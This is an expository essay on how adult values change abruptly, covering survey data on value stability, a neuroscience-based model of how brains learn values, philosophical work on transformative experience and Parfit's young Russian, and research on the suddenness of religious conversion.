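# Abrupt value change in adults through conversion, radicalization, trauma and brain injury

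## What values are, how stable they are in adults, and how a brain might learn them

In psychology, values are lasting goals that guide people's choices across many situations, such as caring for others, staying safe or getting ahead. Most adults keep roughly the same values for decades, but a few seem to change theirs within months or even days, after a religious conversion, recruitment to an extreme cause, a trauma or a brain injury.

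These cases also matter for AI. Some AI researchers expect engineers to one day build a system that learns the way a brain does and keeps learning for as long as it runs. If experience can remake an adult's values, could anyone predict what values such a system would develop? To answer this from the unusual cases, it helps to know first how much values drift in ordinary adults and how a brain might acquire them.

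### Value, desire, trait and belief

A woman whose rent is late finds a wallet on a train with two hundred euros in it. Her concern for treating people fairly, strangers included, is a value, and it shows in her work and her vote as much as in what she does about wallets. The pull she feels to pocket the cash is a desire, which aims at one particular thing and here conflicts with her value. Her tendency to worry is a trait, a stable style of feeling and acting that can go with almost any aim. Her assumption that the card inside carries the owner's address is a belief, a view about how things are that may be true or false.

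Suppose she hands in the wallet, but a year later finds another and keeps it. Her values may have changed, or she may have slid further into debt, become more impulsive, or heard that the staff at the lost-property office steal. It would be hard to tell which from her behavior alone.

### Schwartz's ten values

The most widely used list of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Understanding values*, he describes values as beliefs that carry feeling and as desirable goals that move people to act. (He uses "belief" more broadly than it is used in the wallet example.) His theory arranges ten values in a circle. Neighboring values serve compatible goals, while opposite values conflict, so a person who ranks one high tends to rank the other low. Schwartz (2022) says that people nearly everywhere feel the conflicts between power and universalism and between tradition and hedonism.

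The European Social Survey has measured these values since its first round and adopted a new questionnaire for 2025–26. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) lists the questionnaire's twenty statements, each about an imaginary person. The table paraphrases some of them.

| Value | Wider group | What matters to the imaginary person |
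|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Openness to change | Forming their own opinions |
| Stimulation | Openness to change | Having new experiences of every sort |
| Hedonism | Between openness to change and self-enhancement | Enjoying pleasures |
| Achievement | Self-enhancement | Great success |
| Power | Self-enhancement | Wealth; making others comply |
| Security | Conservation (keeping things as they are) | Personal safety; a strong state |
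| Conformity | Conservation | Never breaking rules |
| Tradition | Conservation | Following cultural, family or religious customs |
| Benevolence | Self-transcendence | Helping the people close to them |
| Universalism | Self-transcendence | Justice for everyone, strangers included |

Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". An older instrument, which *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes as demanding, has people rate 57 value words from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). With either instrument, researchers usually average a respondent's answers for each value, then subtract that respondent's average across all items. Rating everything as important therefore doesn't raise a person's scores. The scores show how important each value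 is relative to the others, so when one rises, at least one other must fall.

The method relies on self-report, and upheaval can leave people unsure which self to describe. Sommer and colleagues tried the new wording on 21 people in Germany, including refugees from Ukraine. Several said they had changed since the war began and asked whether to answer as they were before the war or as they are now. The team added the word "now" to the instructions.

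### How much adult values move

Researchers measure the stability of values in more than one way, and their results sound quite different depending on the measure. Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their places relative to one another. A correlation of 1 between two surveys would mean that everyone kept their place on, say, benevolence, while a correlation of 0 would mean that the first ranking did not help predict the second. Mean-level change is a rise or fall in the group's average. Profile stability is the degree to which a person's own ordering of values stays the same.

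The longest record that covers adults of all ages comes from a Dutch internet panel. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. The rank-order correlation between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, averaged 0.53. Over the full twelve years it averaged 0.44, ranging from 0.38 for power to 0.48 for self-direction. The within-person profiles correlated at 0.61 on average. Twelve-year rank-order stability was considerably lower among the Millennials, who were about 21 at the start, than among the Baby Boomers (0.34 versus 0.47).

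Much of the gap between the twelve-year correlation of 0.44 and a perfect correlation is measurement noise. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites retest correlations that average 0.75 over six weeks, too short a time for many people to have changed much. In the Dutch panel, the correlation drops to 0.53 after one year and falls only another 0.09 over the next eleven. Dividing the twelve-year figure by the one-year figure, a rough way to cancel noise that affects both, gives 0.83, which suggests that people's positions relative to one another shift slowly.

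Average values change even more slowly. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used the same panel but included everyone aged 25 to 70 with usable answers, 10,860 people in all. The fastest reliable change they found was in universalism, which rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people differ). Stimulation and achievement each fell by about 0.015. At these rates, the average person's values would change by at most about a fifth of a standard deviation in a decade.

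Studies in other countries found similar results. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders for three years and described their value priorities as highly stable, except for conservation values among women. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues analyzed two German panels, which ran for 18 and 26 years, and found that values kept changing until about age 40. Self-transcendence and conservation rose with age, while self-enhancement fell. These changes count against the older view, common in political science, that values are fixed from early adulthood, but they don't mean that adult values are volatile.

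Average values can change slowly even while some people change quickly in opposite directions, and the survey is too noisy to identify those people individually. For standardized scores with a correlation of *r* between two surveys, the spread of individual differences is √(2(1 − *r*)), or 0.97 standard deviations when *r* is 0.53. If the differences follow a bell curve, about three people in ten will appear to have moved by more than one standard deviation in a year or two, most of them only because they answered a little differently on the day. Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that about half of the variation in their data lies within persons, and they interpret it as change. But that half also includes noise, and individual differences in steady drift accounted for only one or two percent of the variation.

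It is unclear whether major life events speed up value change. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) pooled 35 studies of events such as education, emigration, war and economic crisis, and found an average change of about a third of a standard deviation. Pop and David predicted no direction of change, and they did not treat the average as a general effect because the studies disagreed so widely. Values changed about as much when the only "event" was the passing of time, by 0.28 to 0.46 standard deviations depending on the group of values. The figure for war and terrorism was much larger, at 0.94 for conservation values, but it came from only three samples, which mixed children with adults.

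Both analyses of the Dutch panel leave out tradition, the only one of Schwartz's ten values whose survey statement mentions religion, and this gap in the baseline matters for religious conversion. The panel used an older list of value words, from which Leijen and colleagues could build only nine of the ten values and Smallenbroek and Stanciu only seven.

### How a brain might come to have values

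Surveys can show whether a person's values change, but not how the person came to have them. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has proposed a model of the brain to explain this. He is interested in what he calls brain-like AGI, an artificial general intelligence that would do the whole range of intelligent work people do, using algorithms for learning and motivation like the brain's.

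In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes (2026) divides the brain by which parts learn their content from scratch, meaning that their output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only through learning within its lifetime. He estimates that these parts make up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume, chiefly the cortex, the striatum (a set of structures deep in the forebrain) and the cerebellum. He calls them the Learning Subsystem. The genome supplies a good deal of this subsystem, including its large-scale wiring and the rules by which its connections change, but not its knowledge. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth, and he calls it the Steering Subsystem.

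The process starts with innate drives. In *Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes describes the Steering Subsystem as a store of inherited reactions, many of which end in a signal to the Learning Subsystem. When the body runs short of food, for instance, it produces the feeling of hunger and begins to reward the cortex for getting food. Similar learning machinery under different rewards yields different animals: a squirrel gets reward for burying nuts, a human for gaining status. (Byrnes admits that this is a simplification.)

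Next comes learning. The cortex builds a model of the world and, out of that model, thoughts and plans. Reward arrives while some thought is active, and the thought gains in pull. A textbook rule from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, shows the principle, though Byrnes's own account is more elaborate. Let *V* be the pull of a thought, *r* the reward that follows and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. After each experience,

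*V*(new) = *V*(old) + α(*r* − *V*(old)).

A man moves to a new town and joins a choir, mostly for the company. If *V*, the pull of choir night, starts at 0, each evening brings a reward of 1 and α is 0.1, then *V* is 0.10 after one evening, 0.19 after two and 0.65 after ten. If the reward then stops, the pull fades gradually and is still 0.38 after five more evenings.

But nothing in the hypothalamus represents a choir, a debt or a reputation, so a theory of values has to explain how inherited circuits can reward or punish ideas that no ancestor ever had. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after blundering in front of a colleague he admires. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to use activity in the cortex to forecast one thing that the Steering Subsystem is about to do,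 such as bring on tears or goosebumps. One of them forecasts how rewarding a thought is overall. The forecasts feed back into the Steering Subsystem, so after enough experience, just thinking of the colleague's raised eyebrow can set off the old reaction.

Once learned, a goal motivates a person on its own. Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals such as getting out of debt. Nobody is born with a drive to avoid debt, yet the thought of paying it off can motivate a person to live frugally for years. In his model, a person weighing a plan responds to how appealing the idea is now and does not need to calculate future pleasure.

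Byrnes extends this to everything people want. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he traces both hunger and the desire for justice to innate reward, though people experience hunger as an urge and endorse the desire for justice as their own. He points out that a game-playing program whose reward is always zero will act at random forever and never commit to a cause. He also cites groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that drive parenting and sociability, much as others drive aggression. The rodent work makes it likely that social feeling has innate roots, but it doesn't show that a person's commitment to fair trials comes from innate reward.

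In these terms, a value would be a very general learned concept, such as fairness or safety, that strongly motivates a person in many situations. The process that formed it never stops. This is called continual learning, and it means that training and use are one process. A typical language model learns during training and then runs with its internal settings fixed, whereas a brain keeps learning as it works. A brain-like AGI would too, and Byrnes expects its desires to keep shifting as it runs, which he considers bad for safety. Its programmers would write the reward function, the code that determines what counts as reward, but the machine would form the concepts that reward became attached to from its own experience.

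This model is one researcher's synthesis. The *Asterisk* essay, which is sympathetic, calls it "far from validated in its details" and notes that the Thought Assessors in particular still lack a full biological account. The essay cites as support a 2023 survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the model puts most of the inherited machinery. This finding fits the model, but other theories could also explain it.

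The main dispute is whether the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes thinks it does, and he counts among his allies Randall O'Reilly and other neuroscientists who build models from simple connected units. He lists as opponents the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialized modules, and others who think evolution has already trained the cortex before birth. This is Byrnes's own grouping, and he says few neuroscientists have considered the question in these terms. Newborns' behavior ought to settle the question, but it is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether a baby who sticks out her tongue at an adult is imitating him, and by three months a baby has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

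If Pinker's side is right, some of people's aims may be built into the cortex from the start, and experience would change those less easily. If Byrnes is right, the stability of values in the Dutch and German panels owes little to inborn content in the cortex. It would come from drives and surroundings that mostly stay the same and from accumulated learning, so a large enough change in any of these could change an adult's values.

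## What counts as abrupt, and what counts as a change of values

People call a change abrupt for at least three reasons. It may have happened quickly, a small cause may have had a large effect, or someone may have noticed the change all at once, however long it had been under way.

A conscript whose outlook changes during a week of heavy shelling has changed fast, but in proportion to the enormous pressure on him. A churchgoer who shrugs off ten years of small disappointments and then leaves for good after one dull sermon has changed out of proportion to the sermon. An emigrant who visits home after fifteen years and can't stand her old friends' talk about money discovers in one evening a change that may have taken all fifteen years.

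Climate scientists face the same ambiguity. In 2002, the US National Academies defined a climate change as abrupt when the climate crosses a threshold and then moves to a new state at its own pace, faster than the cause, which can be too small to detect. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *What defines "abrupt" climate change?* adds a definition based on impact, in which a change is abrupt if it happens too quickly and unexpectedly for people or nature to adapt easily. The threshold definition fits the churchgoer better, and some mathematical models of belief systems produce jumps of this kind. If people work in a similar way, the last event before a change may explain very little of it.

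### What a yearly survey can miss

Suppose Anna and Maria fill in a values survey every 1 January. Over one year, the importance each gives to tradition rises by one standard deviation. Anna's rise happens in one week in July, while Maria's is spread evenly over ten months, starting in February.

| Date | Anna | Maria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January (survey) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 April | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 July | 0 | 0.5 |
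| 1 October | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 January (survey) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The sisters look identical to anyone who sees only the two January rows. If Maria's change had begun in August, the second survey would have measured her halfway through it, at 0.5. But a single survey isn't precise enough to identify a change of that size reliably. With a six-week retest correlation of 0.75, the typical error in one person's score is √(1 − 0.75), or half a standard deviation, so Maria's halfway score would be hard to distinguish from an unchanged score like Anna's with a typical error.

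In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (2008), Adolph, Robinson and colleagues showed the same effect with real data. They took daily records of 32 infant motor skills and deleted days to imitate studies that check every 2 to 31 days. Skills that had come and gone for a while then seemed to arrive in a single step, and the distortion became severe once the gaps exceeded a week. Adult values presumably fluctuate less than infant motor skills, so weekly measurement may not be necessary. Still, dating a change to a particular week requires diaries, letters or frequent interviews from around that time.

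### What can look like a change of values

An accountant joins a church in March. By summer he gives a tenth of his income to its soup kitchen, and on a values survey he ranks benevolence above achievement, which he used to rank first. His values may have changed, but there are other explanations.

He may have changed only his factual beliefs. If he now thinks that God repays gifts tenfold, his donations to the soup kitchen are an investment, and he wants the same thing as before. The test is whether he keeps giving after he loses that belief. If he concludes that no repayment is coming and cancels his standing order, his values probably had not changed.

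A man who suddenly starts giving money away may always have felt the urge and have lost the caution that held it back. Doctors see this kind of disinhibition in some people with frontal lobe damage. It shows mostly in what a person does on the spot, so the test is whether he plans what he can afford to give, keeps to the plan over several months, and stands by his gifts when he is calm. A man who has only lost his caution will tend to splurge and regret it, though one who has also lost insight into his own behavior may regret nothing.

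He may also have taken on the identity of a group that gives. To separate the group's influence from his own values, a researcher could look for gifts that no other member will hear about, or see whether he keeps supporting the soup kitchen if the church quarrels with it. Williams (2020) argues in *Reconceptualising Conversion* that religious speech and a sense of belonging can come before belief and help to produce it. If values develop the same way, a man who fails this test in May might pass it two years later.

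Finally, he may only have changed how he describes himself. He may always have given away a tenth of his income, but now call it service rather than tax planning. His bank statements would show whether his giving had changed. Without such a record, a researcher can ask him to rate himself as he was last year and compare this with the rating he gave at the time. If he now rates his old self much lower on benevolence than he did then, he has probably started to use the scale differently or to describe his past differently.

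More than one of these explanations can be true of the same man. The tests are also slow, and some work only if he first loses something, such as his belief or his church.

### Motivation drift and representation drift

Testing the accountant's beliefs in this way assumes that one can take a belief away and see which values are left. But people's values often grow out of their beliefs. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, describe how learning can change what an agent, human or artificial, in effect pursues. (One of the four is Randall O'Reilly, whom Byrnes counts as an ally.)

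In motivation drift, the agent comes to want something different, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, the agent's concepts change, including the ones that define its goals. For example, someone who wants pets protected might decide that cows are pets too. She still wants pets protected, but she will stop buying beef.

A questionnaire can easily miss representation drift. A man who rates justice for everyone as very important at 20 and again at 30 gets the same score both times, even if at 30 he no longer includes unbelievers in "everyone". A researcher would have to ask him about particular people to detect the difference. Whether this is a change of values depends partly on definition, but it seems reasonable to call it one, because the goal that guides him no longer includes some of the people it used to.

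Herd and colleagues take their main human example from a 2016 dissertation by R. Pärnpuu. A Christian loses their faith but still believes in helping the poor. Helping used to serve the more central goal of following God's word and reaching heaven. Herd and colleagues suggest that it continues without that goal because years of association with the goal have made helping rewarding in itself. The former believer then finds a new justification for helping, such as a moral philosophy or general decency.

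They offer this as a hypothesis and give no data on how often people who leave a religion keep its values. Under the simple learning rule that described the pull of choir night, the pull of helping would fade unless helping brought some reward of its own, such as gratitude or self-respect.

The example also complicates the case of the accountant. If he stops expecting repayment and goes on giving, his values have probably changed since March. But they may have changed after he joined the church, through months of giving, in which case the conversion itself changed only his beliefs.

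### Converting, drifting and transformative experience

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's essay *Opting* (1984–85) sorts big personal decisions by how they look to the person making them. A person who is opting knows that she has a real choice, that it will change her beliefs and desires, and that she can't take it back. A person who is converting also knows that her life is about to change, but she feels compelled and sees no alternative, and afterward she condemns her old life as wrong. A person who is drifting makes a series of small decisions and realizes only later that they determined the course of her life. Ullmann-Margalit mentions a study which found that lawbreakers often drift into a life of crime without ever deciding on one.

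A change of religion is not always converting in her sense. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler, both born Jewish, became Christians to remove obstacles to their careers. She notes that opting and converting may look much the same to an observer, because they differ in how the person sees the situation. She also speculates that people sometimes bring themselves to feel compelled because an open choice is too hard to face. So a convert's report that there was no other way is weak evidence about what caused the change and doesn't show how long it took. Drifting is slow by definition, though the drifter may notice the result all at once.

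Her scheme leaves out turning points that people don't choose, such as an accident, a death in the family or being drafted into a war. It therefore fits religious conversion and some radicalization better than trauma or brain injury.

Ullmann-Margalit also thought that when new evidence alters a few of a person's beliefs, an observer can in principle calculate the effect on the rest. But in a big decision, she argued, too many beliefs and desires shift at once for this calculation, and the person's way of interpreting evidence shifts too, so the person deciding can't know what the new outlook will be like. She compared this to the moment when the figure and the background of a picture trade places.

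L. A. Paul, also a philosopher, built a widely discussed argument on this kind of ignorance in a 2014 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she holds that a transformative experience teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and changes their core preferences. Paul thinks having a first child does both. Tasting durian for the first time only teaches a person what it tastes like. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes this example to Paul and adds that hearing the fruit smells of dead rats isn't enough to know its taste.

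Her argument starts from the standard theory of rational choice, in which a person compares options by how good and how likely their outcomes are. How good it would be to have a child depends largely on what it is like, which a childless person can't know. They therefore can't assign a value to that option. Even if they could, it would be unclear whether to use their present preferences or those they would have as a parent. A footnote in Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they had theirs. He had a child and became just as boring, but he was happy. His earlier and later selves might disagree about whether he chose well.

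The main objection to Paul is that people can learn enough from others to choose rationally. Elizabeth Harman argues that helping to raise a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what parenthood is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a box that pleases everyone who looks inside, though nobody can describe the experience, and conclude that it would be sensible to look. Richard Pettigrew proposes using data on how other people's preferences changed after the same experience. Paul replies that a choice made on such grounds isn't authentic, because the person relies on other people's valuations instead of her own. Paul adds that if raising a sibling did teach Harman what parenthood is like, then the transformative experience came earlier.

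Paul's reply may be right for people deciding about their own lives, but it doesn't stop an outsider from forecasting what will happen to them. A researcher can count how many people with a certain history convert without knowing what faith feels like. Sarah Moss raises a problem that does affect forecasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with an example in which half of the people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't simply apply the figure of one half to herself. Forecasts about converts and recruits would face the same problem, since researchers may not have measured the trait that makes someone an exception.

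### Parfit's young Russian

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he asks her to promise that she never will. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Parfit returns to the case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where the husband is middle-aged when he asks her to revoke the document.

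His ideals fade over years, so the change isn't fast. It also doesn't look disproportionate, since a fortune in land is a strong incentive to think well of landowning. It could be abrupt only for his wife, and only if his request is the first she hears of it. In Ullmann-Margalit's terms he seems to have drifted, except that a drifter sees the change only in retrospect and he expected it.

Whether his values changed is less clear. Parfit stipulates that the man's judgment is clear, unlike that of an addict begging for cigarettes, so disinhibition can't explain the change. A new self-description alone wouldn't lead him to ask for the land back. But he might still want the peasants to prosper and now believe that they would lose the land to moneylenders within a year, which would be a new factual belief. He might have adopted the neighboring landowners' outlook and go back to his old views if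 he moved away. Or he might now take "justice" to mean that a good landlord looks after his tenants, which would be representation drift. However, Parfit calls the older man cynical, which suggests that he no longer cares much about the peasants. If so, his values did change.

Even so, it doesn't follow that he has become someone else. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that a man who loses his socialist ideals keeps many of his memories, character traits and projects. His wife made her promise to the whole of her young husband, "not only to the socialist aspect of him," and she too will have changed in twenty years. Beck also finds the argument inconsistent, because if one self can't bind another by a promise, the young man had no right to sign away his later self's inheritance. Parfit treats the psychological connections between earlier and later selves as a matter of degree,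 so he could accept that much of the young man remains.

Parfit doesn't explain how the young man knows that his ideals may fade. The young man could have watched what happened to other idealistic heirs, the sort of evidence Pettigrew recommends. He would then know that he was at risk, but not whether he would be an exception.

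## Whether sudden religious conversions are sudden

Parfit's young Russian loses his ideals over many years, but Paul, the most famous convert in Christian history, seems to have changed in a moment. In the Acts of the Apostles, Paul (Saul of Tarsus) is nearing Damascus when a light flashes around him and he hears the voice of Jesus, whose followers he has been persecuting.

When researchers ask adults how they came to faith, roughly a fifth to a third say that it happened suddenly, and most of the others describe a process of months or years. The sudden cases matter for prediction because if a person's values could change with nothing leading up to it, nobody could predict the change.

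### James's theory of hidden ripening

The classic view of conversion dates from around 1900 and takes Paul as its model. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, James (1902) says that a person has converted when religious ideas move from the edge of their mind to the center and they come to act habitually on religious aims. This is close to a change of values in Schwartz's sense, since goals that once ranked low now rank high.

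William James, an American psychologist and philosopher, took his statistics from Edwin Starbuck's *The Psychology of Religion* (1899). Starbuck had mostly studied young people from evangelical homes, who usually converted between 14 and 17. They went through the same brooding, doubt and sense of imperfection as other adolescents, but their distress was much more intense and lasted only about a fifth as long. Starbuck concluded that revivalist churches turn a normal stage of growing up into a short crisis. The process of conversion in his data was therefore faster than ordinary adolescent change, but far from instantaneous.

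James set these teenagers aside because he thought they mostly imitated what their churches had taught them to expect. He preferred adults whose experiences seemed original, and he explained them by comparing the mind to a building. Experience can weaken the structure bit by bit while habit keeps it standing. Then a shock or a new idea brings it down, and a more stable structure takes its place. (Attractor models of belief give this picture a mathematical form.)

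James thought the weakening often goes on outside awareness. A person who gives up trying to remember a name may recall it half an hour later without effort. A person given an order under hypnosis can wake up, carry it out on cue and invent a reason for it, with no memory of the order. James argued that the motives behind a conversion can develop unnoticed in the same way and enter awareness once they are fully formed. One of his examples is the French philosopher Jouffroy, who wrote that he had stopped being a Christian long before he knew it, and that he would have been horrified if anyone had accused him of it at the time.

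This doesn't explain why only some people convert suddenly. James looked for an explanation in George Coe's *The Spiritual Life* (1900), a study of 77 people who had converted or had tried to. Those who reported a striking transformation were more responsive to hypnosis and had more often experienced odd impulses, religious dreams or hallucinations on the edge of sleep. Most were what Coe called passive, meaning that they readily took in suggestions from outside. Almost everyone who had hoped for a striking experience at a revival but felt nothing belonged to a type that produces its own suggestions, and Coe inferred that they had persuaded themselves it couldn't happen. He concluded that a person who is emotional, prone to such automatic experiences and passively suggestible will convert suddenly under the right influence.

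James accepted this prediction, though he noted that Coe's numbers were small. Coe also drew it from people whose outcomes he already knew, rather than identifying suggestible people before a revival and waiting to see what they did. Suggestible people may absorb the preacher's idea of what ought to happen to them, which could shape the experience or how they later describe it. Suggestibility would then correlate with sudden conversion even if nothing had been ripening.

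James's idea that sudden conversions ripen beforehand is harder to test. If he is right, sudden converts should often show earlier signs, such as unease or a thought that keeps returning. But when an investigator finds no signs, a defender of the theory can say that the ripening was hidden. When there are signs, they are weaker evidence than they seem, because many people have a pious relative or a guilty conscience and never convert. James also conceded in a footnote that a few conversions, perhaps including Paul's, show no obvious long preparation. He suggested that these might come from a nervous discharge like that of epilepsy or from a mystical cause. These exceptions make it difficult to imagine a conversion that would count against his theory. A fair test would need records from before the change, for both people who later converted and similar people who didn't.

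### Conversion as a search

In the 1960s, sociologists began to describe converts as people who go looking for a faith and gradually adopt it. John Lofland and Rodney Stark's 1965 model, based on a study of a small religious group in California, starts with long-felt tension and a habit of looking to religion for answers. The seeker then meets the group, and friendships inside it come to outweigh those outside. Lewis Rambo's *Understanding Religious Conversion* (1993) lists seven stages: context, crisis, quest, encounter, interaction, commitment and consequences. Rambo doesn't insist that everyone passes through them in this order.

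Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998), in *Spiritual Conversion*, follow the sociologist James Richardson in contrasting this contemporary view with the classic one. Classic researchers looked for causes in the convert's psychology, while later researchers looked at the convert's situation and choices.

The two camps also tended to study different people. Seggar and Kunz, for instance, studied new members of the Mormon church in 1972 and found that their attachment grew slowly while their core beliefs changed little. Zinnbauer and Pargament object that joining a church isn't the same as converting, since people also join for reasons that have little to do with religion. This objection is fair, but counting only radical transformations as conversions also biases the results, because it excludes any gradual ones.

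One study compared 130 Christian students in three groups: those who had undergone a spiritual conversion, those who had become more religious gradually, and those whose religion hadn't changed. The two groups that had changed differed clearly from the unchanged group but not much from each other. So a gradual change may be about as deep as a dramatic one, at least as students remember it.

In 2003 the Swedish psychologist Pehr Granqvist proposed that both views are right about different people. He relied on attachment theory, which holds that a child's bond with its parents shapes how the adult later seeks comfort. People with insecure bonds tend to convert suddenly and in distress, and they find in God the security that their parents didn't give them. People with secure bonds tend to gradually take up the religion of those close to them. Zinnbauer and Pargament cite some earlier support,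 a 1990 study in which Kirkpatrick and Shaver found that adults who remembered a cold, avoidant bond with their mothers were more likely to have converted suddenly. But these adults described their childhoods after they had converted, and converts who have learned to see their old lives as dark may remember their mothers as colder than they were.

### What converts say about timing

John Finney, a Church of England bishop, interviewed about 400 people and then used a wider questionnaire for his 1992 book *Finding Faith Today*. Most of his English respondents described a gradual change. Wakefield and Cartledge (2002) later surveyed people training to be Anglican or Methodist ministers, who reported sudden conversions more often. Perhaps a dramatic conversion makes people more likely to seek ordination. Trainee ministers have also told their story more often than most people, which may have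 affected how they describe it.

A larger American study, described in Stone's *Toward a Wesleyan Theology of Evangelism and Social Action*, used most of Finney's questions with 1,800 adults who had recently come to a faith, 1,200 of them as Christians. In Canada, Jeremy McClung and John Bowen surveyed 318 people who had become Christians as adults (Frankling 2024, *No clear down trend in conversions*). The 2004 General Social Survey was conducted face to face with a random sample of American adults. Half of the 1,328 people who answered its questions on religious change had been through at least one such change (Smith 2005, *Spiritual and Religious Transformations in America*). The interviewers asked them to describe in their own words what led to the change, what happened and what followed.

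| Study | Group | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | New evangelicals, US | 35% sudden, 65% gradual |
| Stone | New non-evangelicals, US | 21% sudden, 79% gradual |
| Frankling | Adult converts, Canada | 39% under a year, 19% over ten years, the rest in between |
| Smith | Adults with a religious change, US | 21% described something that happened during the change itself |

The Canadian 39 percent is an upper limit on sudden conversions in that sample, because it covers any process that took less than a year, which could mean eleven months. Stone's figures are more direct, and he says even people new to a faith tradition were likely to take one to three years. He excluded people under 18, among whom he thinks sudden commitments are more common.

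Smith infers from his figure that most religious change happens without anything like Paul's blinding light. This is probably true, but respondents' not mentioning such an experience is weak evidence for it, because their answers were short. Someone who said "my aunt died and I found God" may have had an overwhelming moment that she didn't mention. Also, only a tenth of these respondents said that the experience had led them to change religion.

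The wording of a question can also make people more likely to report sudden change. Smith's survey used the phrase "turning point", and from 1962 Gallup asked Americans whether they had ever had "a moment of sudden religious insight or awakening". Even so, Gallup's *Religious Awakenings Bolster Americans' Faith* concludes that religious experiences are more often gradual than sudden.

The surveys are less clear on whether converts seek out a faith. In every religion Stone studied except Islam, at least 70 percent of new adherents said they had been active seekers to some degree. But when Smith's interviewers asked an open question about what led to the change, half of the respondents mentioned religious activity, mostly ordinary things such as going to services, and few mentioned any special effort. People may agree that they were seeking when a questionnaire asks about it directly. The Canadian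 converts ranked seven events, such as first attending church and first feeling God's presence, in the order they happened, and there was no typical order. This would count against a theory with fixed steps, but not against Rambo's looser one.

### Traditions that expect a moment

In Stone's data, evangelicals were about two-thirds more likely than others to call their conversion sudden. Their churches treat becoming a Christian as a personal surrender to Christ, which can happen in a single moment. By contrast, becoming Catholic usually takes time, since 90 percent of new Catholics attended classes as part of converting, compared with 56 percent of new evangelicals.

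The General Social Survey found a similar pattern in whether people report a turning point at all. Seventy-two percent of members of fundamentalist and evangelical denominations did, compared with about 45 percent of members of moderate and liberal ones. According to The Presbyterian Outlook, Smith thinks evangelicals are more ready for such an experience because their language encourages it.

The most one-sided figures come from John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, whom James quotes. Wesley found 652 members of his London society who were very clear about their experience, and all of them said that their deliverance from sin had happened in an instant. If even one in twenty had called it gradual, he said, he would have believed them. But he counted only members who were clear about their experience, and people whose faith developed gradually are less likely to be clear. Many Methodists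 also believed that a person had not yet received salvation without such a crisis, so members who couldn't remember one had good reason to keep looking for it.

Christians haven't always expected conversion to be sudden. Williams writes that in late antiquity it meant joining a new community and way of life. In the Middle Ages it came to mean entering a monastery, and later the lifelong pursuit of holiness. Luther described it as a daily struggle. The sudden, private and emotional conversion became the model mainly through the American revivals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and James drew many of his cases from that setting. Williams therefore thinks James made a local Protestant pattern look like the general form of conversion. James recognized this danger, and wrote that the same growth would take another form in another faith or country. He chose adults to avoid cases of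 imitation, but most of them had grown up with the same sermons and pamphlets.

A church could increase reports of sudden conversion in several ways. It might attract people prone to sudden conversion, or it might cause such conversions by pressing people toward a crisis, as Starbuck believed. It might also teach its members to describe a slow change as a quick one. The surveys can't distinguish between these possibilities, and only the last would mean that the conversions weren't actually sudden.

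### How retelling can create a moment

The best description of the last process comes from Jonathan Edwards, the New England revivalist preacher whose *Treatise on Religious Affections* James quotes. Edwards had watched many people work out what had happened to them. He wrote that their experience often looks like "a confused chaos" at first. They pick out the parts that resemble the steps their church teaches, then think and talk about those parts until they stand out and the rest fades. This can happen without anyone lying. Edwards added that ministers easily fall into the same habit, because they have to deal with people who insist on clear and distinct steps.

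Suppose a nurse starts going to church with a colleague in October because she is lonely. By Christmas she prays now and then. In February she snaps at a patient and is ashamed for days, and in March she cries during a hymn and feels that God has forgiven her. She is baptized in June. When the congregation asks for her story, she tells them about the hymn because it is the part that sounds like a conversion. After telling it twenty times, she may sincerely remember walking into church on the morning of the hymn as an unbeliever.

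Something similar has happened to Paul's story. Williams points out that in Acts, Paul is blind for three days after the flash of light and neither eats nor drinks. He regains his sight and accepts baptism only after a Christian named Ananias lays hands on him. New Testament scholars also disagree about whether he converted at all. Johannes Munck argued in 1954 that Paul saw his faith in Jesus as continuous with Judaism and that God had called him as he had called the Hebrew prophets. Alan Segal later defended the older view that Paul broke with his former religion.

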